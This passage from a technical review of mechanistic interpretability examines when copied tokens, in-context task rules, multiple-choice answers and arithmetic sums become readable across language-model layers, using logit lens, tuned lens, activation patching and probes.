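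Ortu and colleagues also decoded the other positions and found that, in early layers, the copied word's logit was highest at the word's first occurrence, much as with "plasma". They didn't select rare words, so rarity may matter less than nostalgebraist guessed. However, a raised logit is weaker evidence of preservation than a high rank.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Llama-2 (32, 40 and 80 layers) on a repetition task. Each prompt contains four Chinese words, each written twice in the same frame, and then a fifth written once, which the model has to repeat. At every size, the logit lens's probability for the right word, averaged over 139 words, stays close to zero through the first half of the layers and then rises. The probability for the word's English translation, which would be a wrong answer, starts to rise at about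 the same layers.

When the same models translate into Chinese, the English word rises first, and the Chinese word rises sharply only in the last five layers. A copied Chinese word therefore becomes visible earlier than a translated one. In French, German and Russian, though, the English word rises first even when the models are only copying. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may have to understand the prompt before it can recognise a copying task. They also point to tokenisation, since all of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

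The layout of the prompt gives some support to the first suggestion. The unfinished fifth line ends with the same characters that came before the second word on each of the four earlier lines. If the model only found the longest match to the end of the prompt and continued from there, it would write the second word from one of those lines. To complete the fifth line correctly, it has to use the pattern that the second word on a line repeats the first. The "plasma" prompt doesn't require this step, so it is a purer test of copying, and its copied word appears later.

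Whether a copied token appears late depends on when correct next tokens usually appear. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports this for a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens of text. The logit lens's top token is the correct next token 8.6% of the time after the sixth layer, 22.7% after the ninth and 39.0% at the output. By this standard, a copied word that begins to pull ahead near the middle of a 12-layer model isn't late. Some correct tokens lead much earlier, including those that depend on little more than the current token. For example, "Lincoln" after "Abraham" leads from the first layer.

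The model may also predict memorised text in early layers. In Belrose and colleagues' tuned-lens readings of Pythia 12B, predictions for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* become very confident in early layers once the model has processed "It was the best of times", which they take as a sign of memorisation. If so, copying takes more layers because the model has to fetch the word from elsewhere in the prompt, and not simply because a confident prediction takes that long to form. The comparison is imperfect, because Dickens's sentence repeats itself and the tuned lens can forecast what later layers will do.

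Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used long prompts containing a question and several documents, with the document that held the answer at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The correct token first became the top-ranked prediction in the middle or later layers. When the right document was in the middle of the prompt, the token reached the top rank about as early as it did for the other positions but took many more layers to settle there. The model also answered these prompts worst.

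One possible reason is that wrong answers from the other documents keep competing with the right one after it has appeared. The model must choose the right document before copying from it, so the task is not pure copying. Kongmanee calls the results preliminary and describes the pattern without giving layer numbers, so I'd treat it as a lead, not an established effect.

The most recent reading of a model copying text is the citrus example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", where the next token is "edly", the J-lens showed words such as "orange", "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine" before "edly" replaced them in the final layers. The same late switch occurred when Gurnee and colleagues told the model to do a small calculation in its head while copying the sentence.

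The model can evidently copy correctly even when the J-lens ranks an unrelated word first. The experiment is much weaker evidence about when "edly" enters the state, because the J-lens can rank the next token low even after the state contains it.

Repeated random tokens would be the cleanest test, but no published study seems to compare, across models, the layer at which a copied random token becomes the top prediction. The A B C A B example from Barez and colleagues is hypothetical, as is their description of more complex patterns, where the distribution stays flat until the last few layers.

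### How an induction head copies

The best-understood copying mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it completes the sequence A B ... A with B, where the dots stand for any other tokens.

| After | State at B's position | State at the final A |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | B | A |
| Previous-token head | B, marked "follows A" | A, marked with its own predecessor |
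| Induction head | No change needed | A, plus a vector that raises B's logit |

From every position, the previous-token head attends one place back and adds information about that token to the current position. If A is followed by B, B's position then contains the information that A came before it. This step depends only on distance, so it can happen in an early layer without any search.

Like any attention head, the induction head then computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to, and scores each position by the dot product of the query and that position's key. At the final A, its query matches keys that carry the mark "follows A". Suppose B's position scores 5 and nine other positions score 0. The softmax gives B's position a weight of $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 0.94. The head's output is then almost entirely a transformed copy of what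 it read at B's position, and it raises B's logit.

The head attends to B's position, not to the first A. Without the mark, it could still find the first A by matching identical tokens, but it would then read A instead of the token after it.

A single attention layer can't do this in general. The prompt A B X C A should continue with B, and A C X B A should continue with C. With only one attention layer, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its position, because no earlier head has added information about neighbouring tokens. If we ignore position, a head attending from the final A has the same keys available in both prompts, so its output is the same and can't be right for both.

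In both of these prompts, the right token is three places before the final A, so a head could learn to look three places back, but it would fail if the gap changed. In principle, many heads in one layer could collect the whole prompt at the last position, and the MLP could then compute the next token, but this takes more capacity as prompts get longer. In practice, Olsson and colleagues report induction heads in two-layer attention-only models and none in one-layer models.

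"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. The definition doesn't require the two-head mechanism, which is easier to confirm in small models than in large ones. The paper's evidence that induction heads explain most of what models learn from their prompts is causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. The claim that induction heads contribute to literal copying is much less controversial.

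The mechanism explains why the lens can't find "plasma" in the early layers at the second "say". Those layers can mark the first "plasma" as the word that followed "say", but they do so at the position of that first "plasma". Until an induction head or something similar acts, nothing in particular makes the state at the second "say" favour "plasma", so a better decoder wouldn't find it there either.

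### Finding the token and writing it

Two attention layers are the minimum, and GPT-2 small uses more. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 5.5 is in the sixth layer. In this model, the usual examples of previous-token heads are 2.2 and 4.11, and those of induction heads are 5.5 and 6.9. These induction heads are at about the depth where Ortu and colleagues found that the copied word begins to pull ahead.

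To see which heads put the word on top, one can use direct logit attribution, which splits B's final logit into one share for each component:

$$z_B = \sum_c \frac{w_B \cdot o_c}{s}$$

Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ adds to the residual stream at the last position, and $w_B$ is B's row of the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the learned scale in the final normalisation. The divisor $s$ comes from that normalisation and is again held fixed. There may also be a constant offset that belongs to no component.

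As the toy model showed, a word's score can rise over several layers before the word first ranks first, so these shares can reveal contributions that a list of top tokens omits.

Ortu and colleagues applied the method to the difference between the copied word and the fact, so a positive share favours "Google" over "Apple". Attention contributed more than the MLPs in almost every layer, and a few heads did most of the work. Heads 7.2 and 7.10 together supplied 75% of the positive contribution in their layer. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 supplied 65% in theirs, and heads 10.0 and 10.10 also promoted the copied word strongly. All of them attended mainly to "Google" where it first appeared, which is what an induction head should do on this prompt. (Two other late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the copied word's logit.)

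Ortu and colleagues do not single out heads 5.5 and 6.9. These heads may still matter, because direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output. It leaves out any help a head gives a later head in finding the right position, even when that help is necessary. For example, marking B would add almost nothing to head 2.2's score, because the head does this at B's position and the calculation covers only the last position.

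*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found this kind of division of labour in a related task. GPT-2 small had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The previous-token and induction heads detect that "John" is a repeat and pass on where it first occurred. Later heads use this to direct attention away from "John", and heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 then copy "Mary" to the output.

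To test which heads act directly on the output, Wang and colleagues took the signal each head sends straight to the logits and replaced it with the same head's signal from a sentence with three unrelated names. Doing this to any of these three heads greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary". The heads also copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five tokens each head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

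The literal A B ... A rule can't find "Mary", because the end of the sentence repeats nothing that comes before the name. Yet the same three heads are among the strongest promoters of "Google" in Ortu and colleagues' prompts. They seem to be general copiers that different earlier heads can steer. In GPT-2 small, known induction heads act in the sixth and seventh layers, while much of the direct writing happens in the tenth and eleventh. If the 48-layer GPT-2 had the same proportions, its writing heads would sit at roughly layers 37 to 44. This fits the late appearance of "plasma", but the extrapolation is rough, and the post doesn't identify the heads that copied the word.

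A head's large contribution to a logit also doesn't show that the model depends on that head. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start copying when one removes the usual ones. A high induction score doesn't show dependence either. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added snippets of repeated random tokens to the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. The snippets raised heads' induction scores but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the highest-scoring 2% of heads in each layer caused the largest relative drop in models trained only on natural text. High induction scores therefore show where copying can happen, but one has to intervene on the heads to learn whether it does happen there.

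### Copying tokens and copying words

Most words that a model copies have a meaning, which the model can use to reproduce them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to study Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and found separate attention heads for copying by meaning.

Researchers first gave the model prompts that repeat a sequence of random tokens. In a second run, they replaced the first copy of the sequence so that the model had nothing to copy from. They then inserted one head's output from the intact run at the last position of the text shared by both runs. If the next random token became more probable, the head had carried that token. To find heads that carry a whole word, they used words of several tokens and measured the probability of the second token. For "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax"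 and "wing", they checked whether a head made "ax" more likely before the model had reached "w".

Few heads scored highly on both tests. The token heads attend to the next token to copy, as ordinary induction heads do. The concept heads attend to the end of the next word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word.

Removing the heads confirmed the difference. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7B with their averages, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it still copied lists of English words. Removing the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but left literal copying intact. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranging the rest. After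 the same treatment, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent expression. The results were less clear in Pythia.

This may explain the English words in Wendler and colleagues' copying task. Feucht and colleagues found that concept heads output much the same representation of a word in different languages. If a concept head copies the meaning of a Chinese word, the logit lens could show the English word for it, while a token head promotes the Chinese word directly. The probabilities of both words would rise together. For a French word split into several tokens, the token head can promote only the first fragment, so the English word might well stay more probable for more layers. Nobody seems to have tested this by removing one set of heads and running the lens again.

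Most concept heads are somewhat before the middle of the models, while token heads are more scattered and more likely to be in late layers. Random tokens have no meaning to copy, so copying them should depend on the token heads, and they should become visible in later layers than ordinary words do.

### How much of the delay this explains

In GPT-2 small, the attention heads explain fairly well when the copied word appears. The word gains little support before the induction heads act, and much of its direct support comes from heads in layers near the end. This explanation tells us less about Llama-2-7B, where two of the studies above seem to disagree.

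In Wendler and colleagues' readings, the copied word has almost no probability in the first half of this model's 32 layers. But the third-strongest token-copying head that Feucht and colleagues found in the model (11.2) and one of the concept heads (13.23) are both in that half. In the patching test for head 11.2, the inserted output was the only source of information about the missing random token, and it made that token more probable. The token's identity must therefore have reached the last position by layer 11.

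The studies make it likely that the lens missed a copied Chinese word at layer 11, but they don't prove it because their prompts differ. In the first half of the model, the lens's distributions have an entropy of about 14 bits. A uniform distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have about 15, so the lens barely favours any token there. The word may already be present in a form that the unembedding can't decode yet.

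Looping text raises the same doubt about the 2020 example in which only the upper half of GPT-2 followed the pattern. After several rounds, induction heads have many earlier copies to find. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) studied loops in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. The heads it identifies as promoting the loop's next token are in layers 4, 8, 9 and 10, all in the lower half.

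Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that arose after ordinary text with loops they started by writing a sequence twice. Two of the heads were active in both, and each kind of loop also used one head that the other didn't. So partly different heads can produce the same copied text. The researchers decoded each head with a trained correction like the tuned lens's, so some of the early support may be a forecast of the final output. Even so, their result makes it risky to conclude from the 2020 plot that lower layers can't detect repetition.

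The output step may also make copying harder. To copy a token in the usual way, a model must produce a vector that singles it out from the whole vocabulary, even when the token's position in the prompt is already clear. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, October 2026) adds a second output head that points to an earlier position and copies the token there. Models with this head relied on fewer induction heads and needed less training to reach the same accuracy. Standard transformers failed a simple copying task when the vocabulary was large. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to better training signals, and they did not measure whether the pointer changes the layer at which a copy becomes readable. But their design does show that a model can copy a token without writing its identity into the state at the last position, in which case it would not be detectable there with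 any of the lenses.

Activation patching on repeated random tokens could measure how much of the delay comes from the decoder. The test would use two prompts that differ only in the token to be copied, B in one and C in the other. At each layer, the state at the last position of the B prompt would replace the corresponding state in the C prompt, to see whether B's final probability rises. The first layer where it rises would show when B's identity had arrived, and the logit lens on the same prompts would show when B became visible. The test should track the rise in B's probability rather than wait for B to rank first, because later heads would still copy C from the second prompt and might keep B from ranking first.

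## When examples in the prompt set a pattern, what settles first, the kind of answer or the answer?

Copying explains only part of what a model can do with its prompt. The right continuation of "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Poland →" is "Warsaw", which isn't in the prompt. A model that only copied what followed earlier arrows would write "Paris" or "Tokyo". To get "Warsaw", it has to work out from two examples that each country goes with its capital, and then recall Poland's capital from training. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

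If the model first found the kind of answer and then the answer, the lens would show a mix of capitals in the top ranks after some middle layer, and "Warsaw" would pull ahead of the others later. Warsaw's first top-1 layer would miss the first of these steps. One can see both by splitting Warsaw's probability into two factors:

$$P(\text{Warsaw}) = P(\text{a capital}) \times P(\text{Warsaw} \mid \text{a capital})$$

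Suppose all capitals together have a probability of 0.80 after layer 15, and Warsaw has a twentieth of that, or 0.04. After layer 20, capitals have 0.90 and Warsaw has nine tenths of that, or 0.81. Almost all of Warsaw's rise comes from its larger share among capitals, because the total for capitals was already high. The published experiments mostly track ranks instead of probabilities, so they show the two steps less directly.

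### The country comes before the capital

The best-known readings show a different order. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied the logit lens to six models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). Each prompt contained one solved example. One task asked for the capitals of 248 countries and territories, and another for the past tense of 1,567 verbs. A third used 200 questions about coloured objects, but the researchers looked only at whether the model capitalised the colour as the example did, changing "brown" to "Brown".

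When GPT-2 Medium (layers 0 to 23) is asked for the capital of Poland, its top-ranked tokens are nonsense up to layer 11. "Poland" ranks first from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. Merullo and colleagues call these stages argument formation, function application and saturation. The argument is the word the question is about, the function is "capital of", and saturation means the top token no longer changes. Averaged over correctly answered prompts, the argument rises in the ranks and then falls as the answer overtakes it, roughly two thirds of the way through most of the models. The pattern looks sharper in deeper models, perhaps only because they have more layers to measure.

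So the first recognisable word is neither the answer nor another word of the same kind. The model may already represent the kind of answer at that point, because the curves follow only two tokens and the state may hold the rule in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode.

The capital prompts are also a weak test of whether the model can infer a rule from examples, since they explicitly include the question "What is the capital of Poland?" When Merullo and colleagues left out the example, "Poland" still ranked first from layer 18 to layer 22. But "The" ranked first at the last layer, and the model wrote "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". In this case, the example seems mainly to have made the model reply with a bare name.

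To find out what turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", Merullo and colleagues drew on an old observation about word vectors, that the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same for every country:

$$e(\text{Warsaw}) - e(\text{Poland}) \approx e(\text{Beijing}) - e(\text{China})$$

If the residual stream has this property, a layer can add one fixed vector and turn whichever country is present into its capital. The researchers took the vector that the MLP at layer 19 had added in the Poland prompt. They gave the model a meaningless text, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which normally makes it predict "China", and replaced the output of the last few MLPs with that vector. "Beijing" became the top prediction.

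Across all the countries, the right capital ranked first in 21.3% of cases, and its typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, so it shifts predictions from countries towards capitals fairly generally, but far from reliably. With similar vectors for other tasks, the capitalised word ranked first in 53.5% of cases and the past tense in 7.8%.

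Replacing the output of just one MLP also raised the answer, though not to first place. The effect was roughly the same at any layer from 18 on. Several layers probably add similar vectors. If so, the scores change more gradually than the sudden change of the top token suggests.

The argument stage disappears when the model can copy the answer. With "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" at the start of the prompt, "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 16, three layers earlier than without that sentence, and "Poland" did not lead beforehand. Copying an answer and working it out also depend on different parts of the model. When Merullo and colleagues removed 24 MLPs from BLOOM, its accuracy on the colour questions fell by 17% if the prompt contained the exact answer, and by 73%, to about 1%, if the model had to capitalise the word itself.

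Not every recalled answer goes through a stage where the input, such as a country, ranks high before the answer, such as its capital. GPT-2 Medium gave a named person's nationality correctly 73% of the time and a country's official language 71% of the time, yet the name or country barely rose in the rankings across the layers, so these models evidently have other ways to reach an answer. The stage appeared mainly for relations in which each input has its own output, whereas many people share a nationality. The inserted vectors also worked less well in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, except for capitalisation.

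### The rule without the question

A different kind of experiment separates the rule from the item to which the model applies it. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". The researchers first gave the model the examples followed by a different fruit, "Plum →", and saved the state at the last arrow after some layer $L$. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's state after layer $L$ with the saved one. Since this second prompt contained no examples and the first didn't contain "Corn", the saved state must have carried the rule if the model now answers "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues therefore call it a task vector.

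They tried this with 18 tasks on seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families. With the best $L$, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt, compared with 10–20% when they had neither examples nor vector. In LLaMA 13B, accuracy on capitals was 0.17 with neither, 0.84 with the vector and 0.86 with the examples. The best $L$ was a middle layer, and it hardly varied between LLaMA models of different depths.

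The vector can also override examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues showed the model examples of putting verbs into the past tense but inserted a vector for the "-ing" form, and the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. They ran two similar tests, one with the next letter and the capital letter as the conflicting tasks, the other with the last and first items of a list. The model followed the inserted vector in 77% and 78% of cases, respectively.

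These results show that a middle state can hold the rule without the answer, and that the remaining layers are enough to find it from there. They don't establish that an ordinary run extracts the rule before it starts on the answer. When "Corn" is in the prompt from the start, the layers before $L$ may begin to work on it while they are still extracting the rule, and the method is designed to remove any such early work.

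Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the rule back to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "France" might be followed by "Tokyo", and the model could no longer reliably tell what the task was. Then they replaced one head's output at the last position with that head's average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the right answer gained in probability. Only a small number of heads had much effect. In GPT-J, the researchers kept the ten strongest of 448 heads and added up their average outputs for each task:

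$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{\text{ten heads}} \text{average output on intact prompts}$$

They call $v_{\text{task}}$ a function vector. The ten heads mostly attend to the example answers, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and cluster somewhat before the middle of the network. On prompts with no examples, adding the vector about a third of the way through GPT-J raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both results cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector can trigger.

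The effect fell off sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers. The vector therefore seems to need later layers that use it to look up the right city. If it only raised the scores of all capitals, it should work at least as well near the end, because anything added to the residual stream also reaches the unembedding directly.

### Does the rule look like a kind of answer?

Some function vectors decode to words of the right category. When Todd and colleagues decoded GPT-J's function vector for capitals, the top five tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The vector for the past tense gave "received", "changed" and "killed", and the one for plurals gave words such as "cards" and "stocks". These vectors are averages over many prompts, so they can't single out any one prompt's answer. They are still close to what we'd expect if the kind of answer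 settled first, because a few heads in the first half of the network produce output that the unembedding maps to members of the right category.

But some vectors that work don't decode to useful tokens. Todd and colleagues' English–French vector decoded to nonsense, although adding it let GPT-J translate 44.7% of the test words. Hendel and colleagues' task vector for capitals decoded to city names in GPT-J, but in Pythia 12B it decoded to "the", "in", "a" and single letters, even though inserting it raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.58. The absence of capitals when a lens is applied to the middle layers is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't yet identified the task.

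The kind of answer is also less specific than the rule. Antonyms and synonyms of an English adjective are both English adjectives, so the kind alone doesn't determine which the model should give. Todd and colleagues tested how much of a function vector's effect comes from the words it decodes to. They built new vectors that gave nearly the same probabilities over the original's top 100 tokens but could otherwise differ.

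| Task | Accuracy with the function vector | Accuracy with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% |

Pushing towards the right kind of word recovered most of the effect for capitals, but almost none for antonyms and translation. Capitals are probably different because the country and a push towards city names together nearly determine the answer. So a category of words that the lens shows in a middle layer may be a by-product of the rule rather than the part that later layers use.

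*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the model builds a task vector as a weighted sum of the examples, but describes the mechanism as poorly understood. Under the test in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a vector has formed if inserting it works clearly better than giving the model no examples and nearly as well as giving it the examples. LLaMA 13B's vector for capitals passes easily, while Pythia 12B's is borderline, since the model reaches 0.82 with the examples.

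### Days, months and numbers

When continuing an ordered sequence, a model may not need separate steps to settle the kind of answer and the answer itself. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," moving to the next item gives both a day and the particular day, "Thursday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads in many large language models that map a token to the next one in its natural order, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". The same heads increment months and numbers. Across different architectures and sizes, they rely on shared "mod 10" features, which group numbers by their remainder after division by ten. For example, 7, 17 and 27 would share one feature, and 8, 18 and 28 would share another.

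A successor head could in principle raise "Thursday" above the other days as soon as it acts, with no earlier layer at which days in general fill the top ranks. I don't know of a lens experiment that checks this. But there is a hint in Hendel and colleagues' results that moving forward comes more easily to models than other rules of equal difficulty. With examples in the prompt, LLaMA 13B gave the next letter of the alphabet correctly 94% of the time and the previous letter only 50% of the time. Successor heads might explain the gap, if they handle letters too. A simpler explanation is that people rarely write the alphabet backwards, so the model has seen little of it. (A prompt can also combine an increment with another rule, for example by showing sums that are all one too high.)

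### First the options, then the choice

Tasks with a short, fixed list of answers make the two steps easier to separate, because the researcher knows every member of the category. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (revised March 2026) has the most direct evidence. The study used the tuned lens on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, with four solved examples in each prompt. The four tasks were answering exam questions with options A to D (MMLU), labeling a sentence as positive or negative (SST), judging whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

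In all four tasks, the valid options reached the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers. The earliest layers mostly predicted very common tokens. The order among the valid options settled much later. On MMLU, Pythia's top choice kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" had the better average rank almost until the last layer. GPT2-XL favoured particular options even more strongly.

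The model may collect the options through a form of copying. The words "positive" and "negative" appear as answers in the SST examples, and heads that attend to earlier answers, like those Todd and colleagues found, could make both more likely without using the new sentence. Choosing between them requires the new sentence, which plausibly explains why the choice comes later.

Since the tuned lens can forecast the final output, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* checked the result with activation patching. The researchers ran an SST prompt and copied the state at the answer position after one layer into the same layer and position of an MMLU run. Patching at early layers made little difference to the type of output, and the model still gave a letter from A to D. The model answered "positive" or "negative" instead when the patch was made at later layers.

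This makes sense because, after an early replacement, later attention heads can still read the exam question at other positions and write its letters into the state. If the replacement comes late, too little of this processing remains to displace the inserted answer.

The researchers also used the tuned lens alone to predict the layer where the switch happens. For MMLU, they took the first layer at which the top four tokens were exactly the four options, and for SST, the first at which the top two were exactly the two labels. The predictions matched the patching results well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but failed in Llama3-8B. In that model, "neutral" appeared among the top SST tokens although it wasn't an option, and a lowercase letter sometimes ranked in the top four on MMLU, which made the predicted layer later. The failure seems to be due more to the strict criterion than to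 the model, though it also shows that other tokens can rank alongside the options.

The patching confirms, without any lens, that the state settles on one set of options partway through the network. It gives less support to the claim that the choice within the set comes later, because a late SST state carries both the set and a particular choice. For now, the evidence for that order comes mainly from the tuned lens. Patching between two SST prompts with opposite answers would test the choice separately. If the sentiment began to transfer only several layers after the set of options did, the two steps would be well established.

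### The Hard Decision Layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) studied only the choice among options. They gave four models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to rank the option letters against one another after each layer. They took 100 questions from each of four datasets and reduced every question to four options. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, QASC requires combining facts, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and SuperGPQA is at graduate level.

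The prompts contained no solved examples. They told the model to output only a letter and ended with "The correct option is: (", so there was little doubt about the kind of answer. They therefore test when the model settles on an option, not how examples set a pattern.

The Hard Decision Layer is the layer with the largest improvement in the average rank of the option that the model finally picks. The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed. It subtracts the previous layer's rank from the current one and looks for the maximum, which would find the layer where the eventual choice loses the most ground. In Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the average rank goes from 2.42 to 1.01 at layer 25, so the printed difference is −1.41, the opposite of a maximum. The reported layers fit the verbal definition, which corresponds to

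$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell \big[\,\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\,\big]$$

where $\bar r_\ell$ is the average rank after layer $\ell$. Random ordering of four options would give 2.5, so Qwen goes from almost no preference for its eventual answer to ranking it first nearly every time. These are the accuracies on CommonsenseQA:

| Model | Hard Decision Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy from that layer | Accuracy at the output |
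|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether the first two accuracies come from neighbouring layers or are averages over all earlier and later ones. The average ranks do come from neighbouring layers, so the jump at a single layer is real, at least in Qwen.

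"Hard decision" describes Qwen much better than the other models. Llama gains another 17 percentage points of accuracy after its supposed decision, and Granite gains 16. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could remove the layers after the decision without losing accuracy on such questions, but by their own figures this would make Llama much less accurate. They also describe accuracy before the decision layer as close to the 25% expected from guessing. This is true of Qwen, but Mistral's 45% is too high to be chance with 100 questions.

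The layer is fairly stable within a model, with some exceptions. On SuperGPQA, it shifts from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on separate SuperGPQA questions, the layer returned to 18. The jumps are smaller on SuperGPQA, so noise from a sample of 100 could change which one is largest. Larger models reached the layer at a smaller fraction of their depth, but the four models come from four different developers, so size may not be the reason.

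Neither changing the number of options from three to five nor replacing the letters with Arabic or Roman numerals changed the layer for Qwen or Llama. But with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy was 0.57 from the layer on and 0.77 at the output, a much more gradual rise than with letters. The questions and answers were the same, so I suspect the layer partly reflects how easily the model can write a particular label. The model may have identified the right option by its content earlier, then converted it to "B" or "ii".

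Because the study ranks only the labels, it also can't show whether the letters were already near the top of the full vocabulary when one of them came first, as tuned-lens readings of other models suggest. As Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note, the ranking ignores other ways of naming an option, such as "b" or "second", so it could miss a middle layer's preference for the right option.

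## When a model adds two numbers, is the sum computed before it can be read?

When a multiple-choice answer appears late, the model may have found the right option earlier and needed more layers to turn it into "B" or "ii". Small sums let researchers look for this kind of delay more directly, because they can train a linear probe to find the sum in whatever form the state holds it. In a 32-layer Llama model, probes identify the sum almost perfectly by layer 19, but the logit lens most often first ranks it top at layer 30. A probe can do part of the addition itself, so these results alone don't show that the model adds first and then takes about ten layers to convert the result into a token. Experiments on an older model, GPT-J, support that order fairly well.

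### One token or three

The tokeniser determines how much of the sum the model predicts at once. Llama-3-8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so it must predict the answer to 348 + 277 in one step, and the lens can show "625" as a whole. Qwen3 and Gemma split numbers into digits, so they predict "6", then "2", then "5", each at its own position.

The model has to account for the carry before it writes the "6", because it writes from left to right while carries move from right to left. The hundreds column gives only 3 + 2 = 5, and the extra 1 comes from 48 + 77 being more than 99. The final "5" depends only on 8 and 7. A lens reading from Qwen3 therefore concerns one column and whatever carries into it, while a reading from Llama concerns the whole sum. A random guess is right 10% of the time among the ten digits and 0.1% of the time among Llama's thousand number tokens.

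Older models have single tokens for a smaller range of numbers, up to 361 in GPT-J and 557 in Pythia-6.9B (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*). This is one reason most experiments use small numbers.

### Where the probes and the lens disagree

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, compared probes with the lens in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 348+277 = ", and both methods used the state at the final space, from which the model predicts the answer. At every layer, Yan trained a separate classifier that turns the state $h$ into one score per class:

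$$o = Wh + b$$

A probe's answer is the class with the highest score, and Yan tested each probe on problems it had not been trained on. Some probes predicted whether a particular column produced a carry. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19. Others predicted the sum. Their accuracy was near chance up to layer 8, improved sharply around layer 16, and was close to 100% from layer 19.

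Yan then ran the logit lens on 1,000 problems with three-digit sums. The correct token first ranked top somewhere between layers 23 and 31 in every case, most often at layer 30 (45.4% of the problems). The peak is slightly uncertain because the paper's analysis section puts it at layer 28. The paper's definition of the lens also omits the model's final normalisation, and if the code does too, some of these layers could be wrong.

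The comparison also favours the probes because each sum probe chose among only ten answers, such as 500 to 509, while the lens ranked the whole vocabulary. A fairer test would use the lens to rank only the same ten tokens. The probes in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) chose among 1,000 possible answers and were still highly accurate in Llama-3-8B from layer 16 onwards, but only at the last position.

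Yan describes a further stage, after the sum, in which the model represents the individual digits. Probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits became accurate only in the last layers, after about layer 28. The delay is more likely due to too little training data, since a state that separates 503 from 504 at layer 19 should already separate the 500s from the 600s. The digit probes had about 800 training problems, compared with about 3,200 for the sum probes, and a Llama-3-8B state has 4,096 entries. With so few examples, a probe can easily miss information that is in the state.

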